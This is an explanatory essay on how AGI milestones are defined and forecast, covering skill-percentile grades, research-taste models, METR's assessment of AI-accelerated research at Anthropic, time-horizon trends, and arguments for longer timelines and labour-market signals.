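In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI against human performance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds.) "Emerging" AI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. "Competent" AI is at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" AI at the 90th and "virtuoso" AI at the 99th, while "superhuman" AI beats everyone. A general system must meet a grade's standard on most cognitive tasks, so a competent AGI may be superhuman at some of them. An AI that proved famous conjectures but failed at most office work would still count as emerging.

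Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, uses a different threshold, "minimal AGI", which is AI that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. AI must cover that whole range, so the date it reaches minimal AGI depends on the last common skill it learns.

Survey questions often don't specify which worker is the benchmark. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The median date for automating every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording affected the answers more than any considered view of whether AI automates the median or the tails first.

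*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines its milestones more precisely. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Milestone | Whom AI has to match | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
| Minimal AGI | A typical person | What people can typically do |
| Automated coder | An AI company's whole coding staff | Coding |
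| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researcher | AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | The best experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Nobody; it is beyond the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

By the last definition, the distance from the median person to the best determines how far away superintelligence is. If Yudkowsky is right that the human range is narrow, AI that has matched the best people is nearly superintelligent.

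### What a top researcher is worth

The AI Futures Model first estimates when AI will automate coding, and then how quickly AI will gain "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that taste has a skewed distribution across researchers, with each standard deviation above the median multiplying the value of an experiment by the same factor. The model originally counted a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, as 3.7 times as valuable per experiment as the median researcher, which implies a factor of about 1.53 per standard deviation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland raised the 3.7 to 4, Halstead chose 4.35, and Kokotajlo's estimate was already very close to 4.

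If the gap from the median researcher to the best is about three standard deviations, an AI that gains one standard deviation a year takes three years to cross it, and one that gains three a year takes one. A "superintelligent AI researcher" in the model has to be six standard deviations above the best researcher, where an experiment is worth about 50 times the median researcher's. At the same constant speeds, that would take the slower AI six more years and the faster one two.

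The model also implies that a laboratory gains little when AI passes its median researcher. AI replaces every researcher it is better than, and the laboratory's taste is the average of the remaining researchers and the AI. Suppose a team has five researchers, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the median.

| AI's taste | Team's average value per experiment | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
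| No AI | 1.19 | – |
| One standard deviation below the median | 1.23 | 4% |
| Median | 1.37 | 15% |
| One above | 1.69 | 42% |
| Two above, equal to the team's best | 2.33 | 96% |
| 3.1 above, the 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 211% |

Most of the gain comes after AI passes the median. When a forecaster using the "competent" grade would declare a milestone, two of the team's five researchers are still better than AI. A plain average may also undervalue the best researchers, since they often choose the directions everyone else works on.

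There is little evidence for these settings. The modellers' own survey on the shape of the curve had 12 respondents. Jaffe and Sherburn's test measures speed more directly. If their doubling time of three months applied to all of research taste, AI would go from median to best in about six months. But that test gave the models their research problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

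### A forecast that keeps moving

The model's dates have quickly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher went from 2031 in December 2025 to around the end of 2028 by August 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar shift in the median date for an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland.

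The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

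In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of that had been less than 4 per cent even under the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

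These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. In the median case in those runs, AI's taste matched a median researcher's in September 2026. AI would then go from matching the median researcher to matching the best in about five months, a rate of more than seven standard deviations a year. The date is later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

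Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the forecasters overestimated AI's contribution. If Anthropic gave its researchers twice as much computing power for experiments as the trend implies, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of headcount to keep using the newest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies work only about 1.3 times as fast.

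These objections are strong against the 1.7 figure but weaker against the finding that progress has sped up. AI could be speeding up research and still not match the best researcher by February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts that the change is real but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

### Hours instead of people

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't rank people. It is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Historically the horizon doubled about every 210 days, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, but the doubling time was nearer 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.2 years at the historical rate and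 2.7 years at the 2025 rate.

It is hard to say what time horizon would amount to replacing anyone. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, at an 80 per cent success rate, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Horizons are also a poor guide to whether AI matches the median worker or the best one, because the people who set the times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the short ones.

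Time horizons also vary greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports a horizon on easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that horizons inside companies are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At 80 per cent success, projections from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI measured on its staff's real requests, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because staff ask for things no agent could do, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Both results fit Wei's rule about verification, since AI is furthest ahead where a computer can check the work.

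For this reason Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up factor of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation of coding corresponds to a factor of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

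METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* drops the distinction between coding and taste altogether. It has 8 settings where the AI Futures Model has 33, and tracks only f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If people work only on the remaining tasks and AI's part takes no time, research labour becomes

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

times as productive. At 50 per cent automation the factor is 2, at 90 per cent it is 10, and at 99 per cent it is 100. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves. Whatever improvement takes it from 50 to 73 per cent has to happen again to reach 88 per cent, again for 95 and again for 98, so it never quite reaches 100.

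Thomas Kwa's model gives a median date of late 2032 for AI passing 99 per cent automation of AI research. Kwa built it in about 15 hours in early 2026, chose cautious assumptions and put little weight on the exact year. He built it mainly because one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In both models, AI research speeds up long before AI can do all of it, but in Kwa's the last few per cent of tasks slow everything else, whether people or AI do them.

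### From some tasks to all of them

Warning time depends on how long AI takes to go from doing some work to doing all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured this as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do 100 per cent. Davidson's central estimate was that the later system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. That would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold each year, but Davidson expected about three because investment would rise and AI would help with its own development.

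Davidson's model gave AGI around 2040 with its original settings, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with the faster growth of recent years. The model ranks tasks by how much compute AI needs to do them, so it can describe an AI that does elite work before ordinary work. But a single percentage of tasks automated would not show that order, because 20 per cent could mean processing invoices or proving theorems.

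*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines automate tasks in order of complexity. The result depends on whether there is a limit to how complex people's tasks can be. The table is a simplified illustration that compares two economies. In one, the share of tasks more complex than c is 1/c, so some tasks are always too complex for machines. In the other, tasks are spread evenly up to a complexity limit of 16.

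| Most complex task machines can do | Left to people, no limit | Left to people, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 8 | 13% | 50% |
| 16 | 6% | 0% |

With a limit, people still do half the tasks one doubling before AI does all of them. Automation looks slower in that economy until the very end.

Automation pushes wages down by leaving more people competing for the remaining tasks, while investment in buildings and machines pushes them up by making people's remaining work more valuable. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks exist, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse when machines reach it, and possibly earlier if automation outpaces investment. Until then, wages may rise in either case, so a forecaster can't use rising wages to tell whether a limit exists.

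### The case for longer timelines

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that automated research would set off an explosion. He and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed stock of computing power and data ever more efficiently, and each advance speeds up the next until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

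Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a related argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They say a researcher's job requires so many skills that AI able to do all of it could probably do most other jobs too. On that view, ordinary work is automated before research, or at least at the same time, and a forecaster should look for large changes across the economy before expecting automated research.

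Mathematics is the hardest case for this argument, because AI reached elite work there early. But the argument is about whole jobs, and AI has not taken over all of a mathematician's job.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that forecasters tend to merge: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating with the same computing power. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic clearly points to earlier automation, but is more cautious about continued acceleration. Research labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running out of computing power for experiments, which refutes the most pessimistic views. But experiments could still become the bottleneck later, and discovering the best new algorithms may require larger training runs.

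Tadepalli similarly argues that even a superhuman AI researcher might lack the data to learn other professions, such as law, nursing or management. METR's assessment includes no evidence on whether it could learn them. Kokotajlo replies that faster research would soon remove AI's need for so much data, but nobody can test this yet. AI's mixed record on tasks without clear answers makes Tadepalli's doubt reasonable, though a few more years' delay would still be short by the standards of earlier automation.

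### What each answer would lead us to expect

Suppose AI raises the performance of the weakest workers first, and surpasses the weakest, then the median, then the best. Forecasters in every profession would have as much warning as AI takes to go from the weakest workers to the best, which may be one to three years, judging by recent contests. An early sign would be a shrinking gap in performance between workers, and the extra pay that better workers earn should fall before many jobs disappear. Research would speed up late, because a laboratory gains most when AI nears the level of its top researchers. A laboratory's median researcher is also far more skilled than the median worker elsewhere, so many ordinary professions should change before research does.

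If routine middle work goes first, the share of tasks automated is a better guide than the percentile of worker that AI can match. Research speeds up gradually and then steeply, as in Kwa's formula, as AI takes over coding and monitoring and leaves judgement to people. Wages can mislead forecasters because they may rise during automation. Accounting clerks' pay rose as software took over their routine work, and under Korinek and Suh's upper limit on task complexity, the remaining workers' pay could rise until shortly before it collapses. The change would appear in employment by occupation sooner than in pay.

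If the third answer is right, and AI replaces beginners and strengthens the best, junior hiring is the signal to follow. The fall in young workers' jobs on American payrolls would then be an early warning, even if total employment held steady. But junior hiring is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI of a fixed, middling ability is enough to hurt the least knowledgeable workers and enrich the most knowledgeable, so the same pattern could appear whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty. Senior researchers could also direct many AI assistants, so research could speed up well before AI matched any of them.

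If AI reaches elite work before ordinary work, forecasters who rely on labour statistics would get little or no warning of transformative AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI research would then speed up while most people's jobs and pay looked normal, and the faster research would quickly close the remaining gaps in AI's abilities.

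Events in 2026 fit this order better than the others in one respect, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace while total US payroll employment kept growing. They fit the third answer almost as well, since people at Anthropic still direct much of the work. Among elite tasks, AI seems able to choose experiments for a given problem, but it may not be able to choose the problem. The jump from median to best in five months assumes that one number measures both abilities.

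The effects on jobs could lag even if Patel is right about research. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The power loom and the dial exchange took decades to spread. AI should spread faster, but wages and employment would still lag behind its capabilities.
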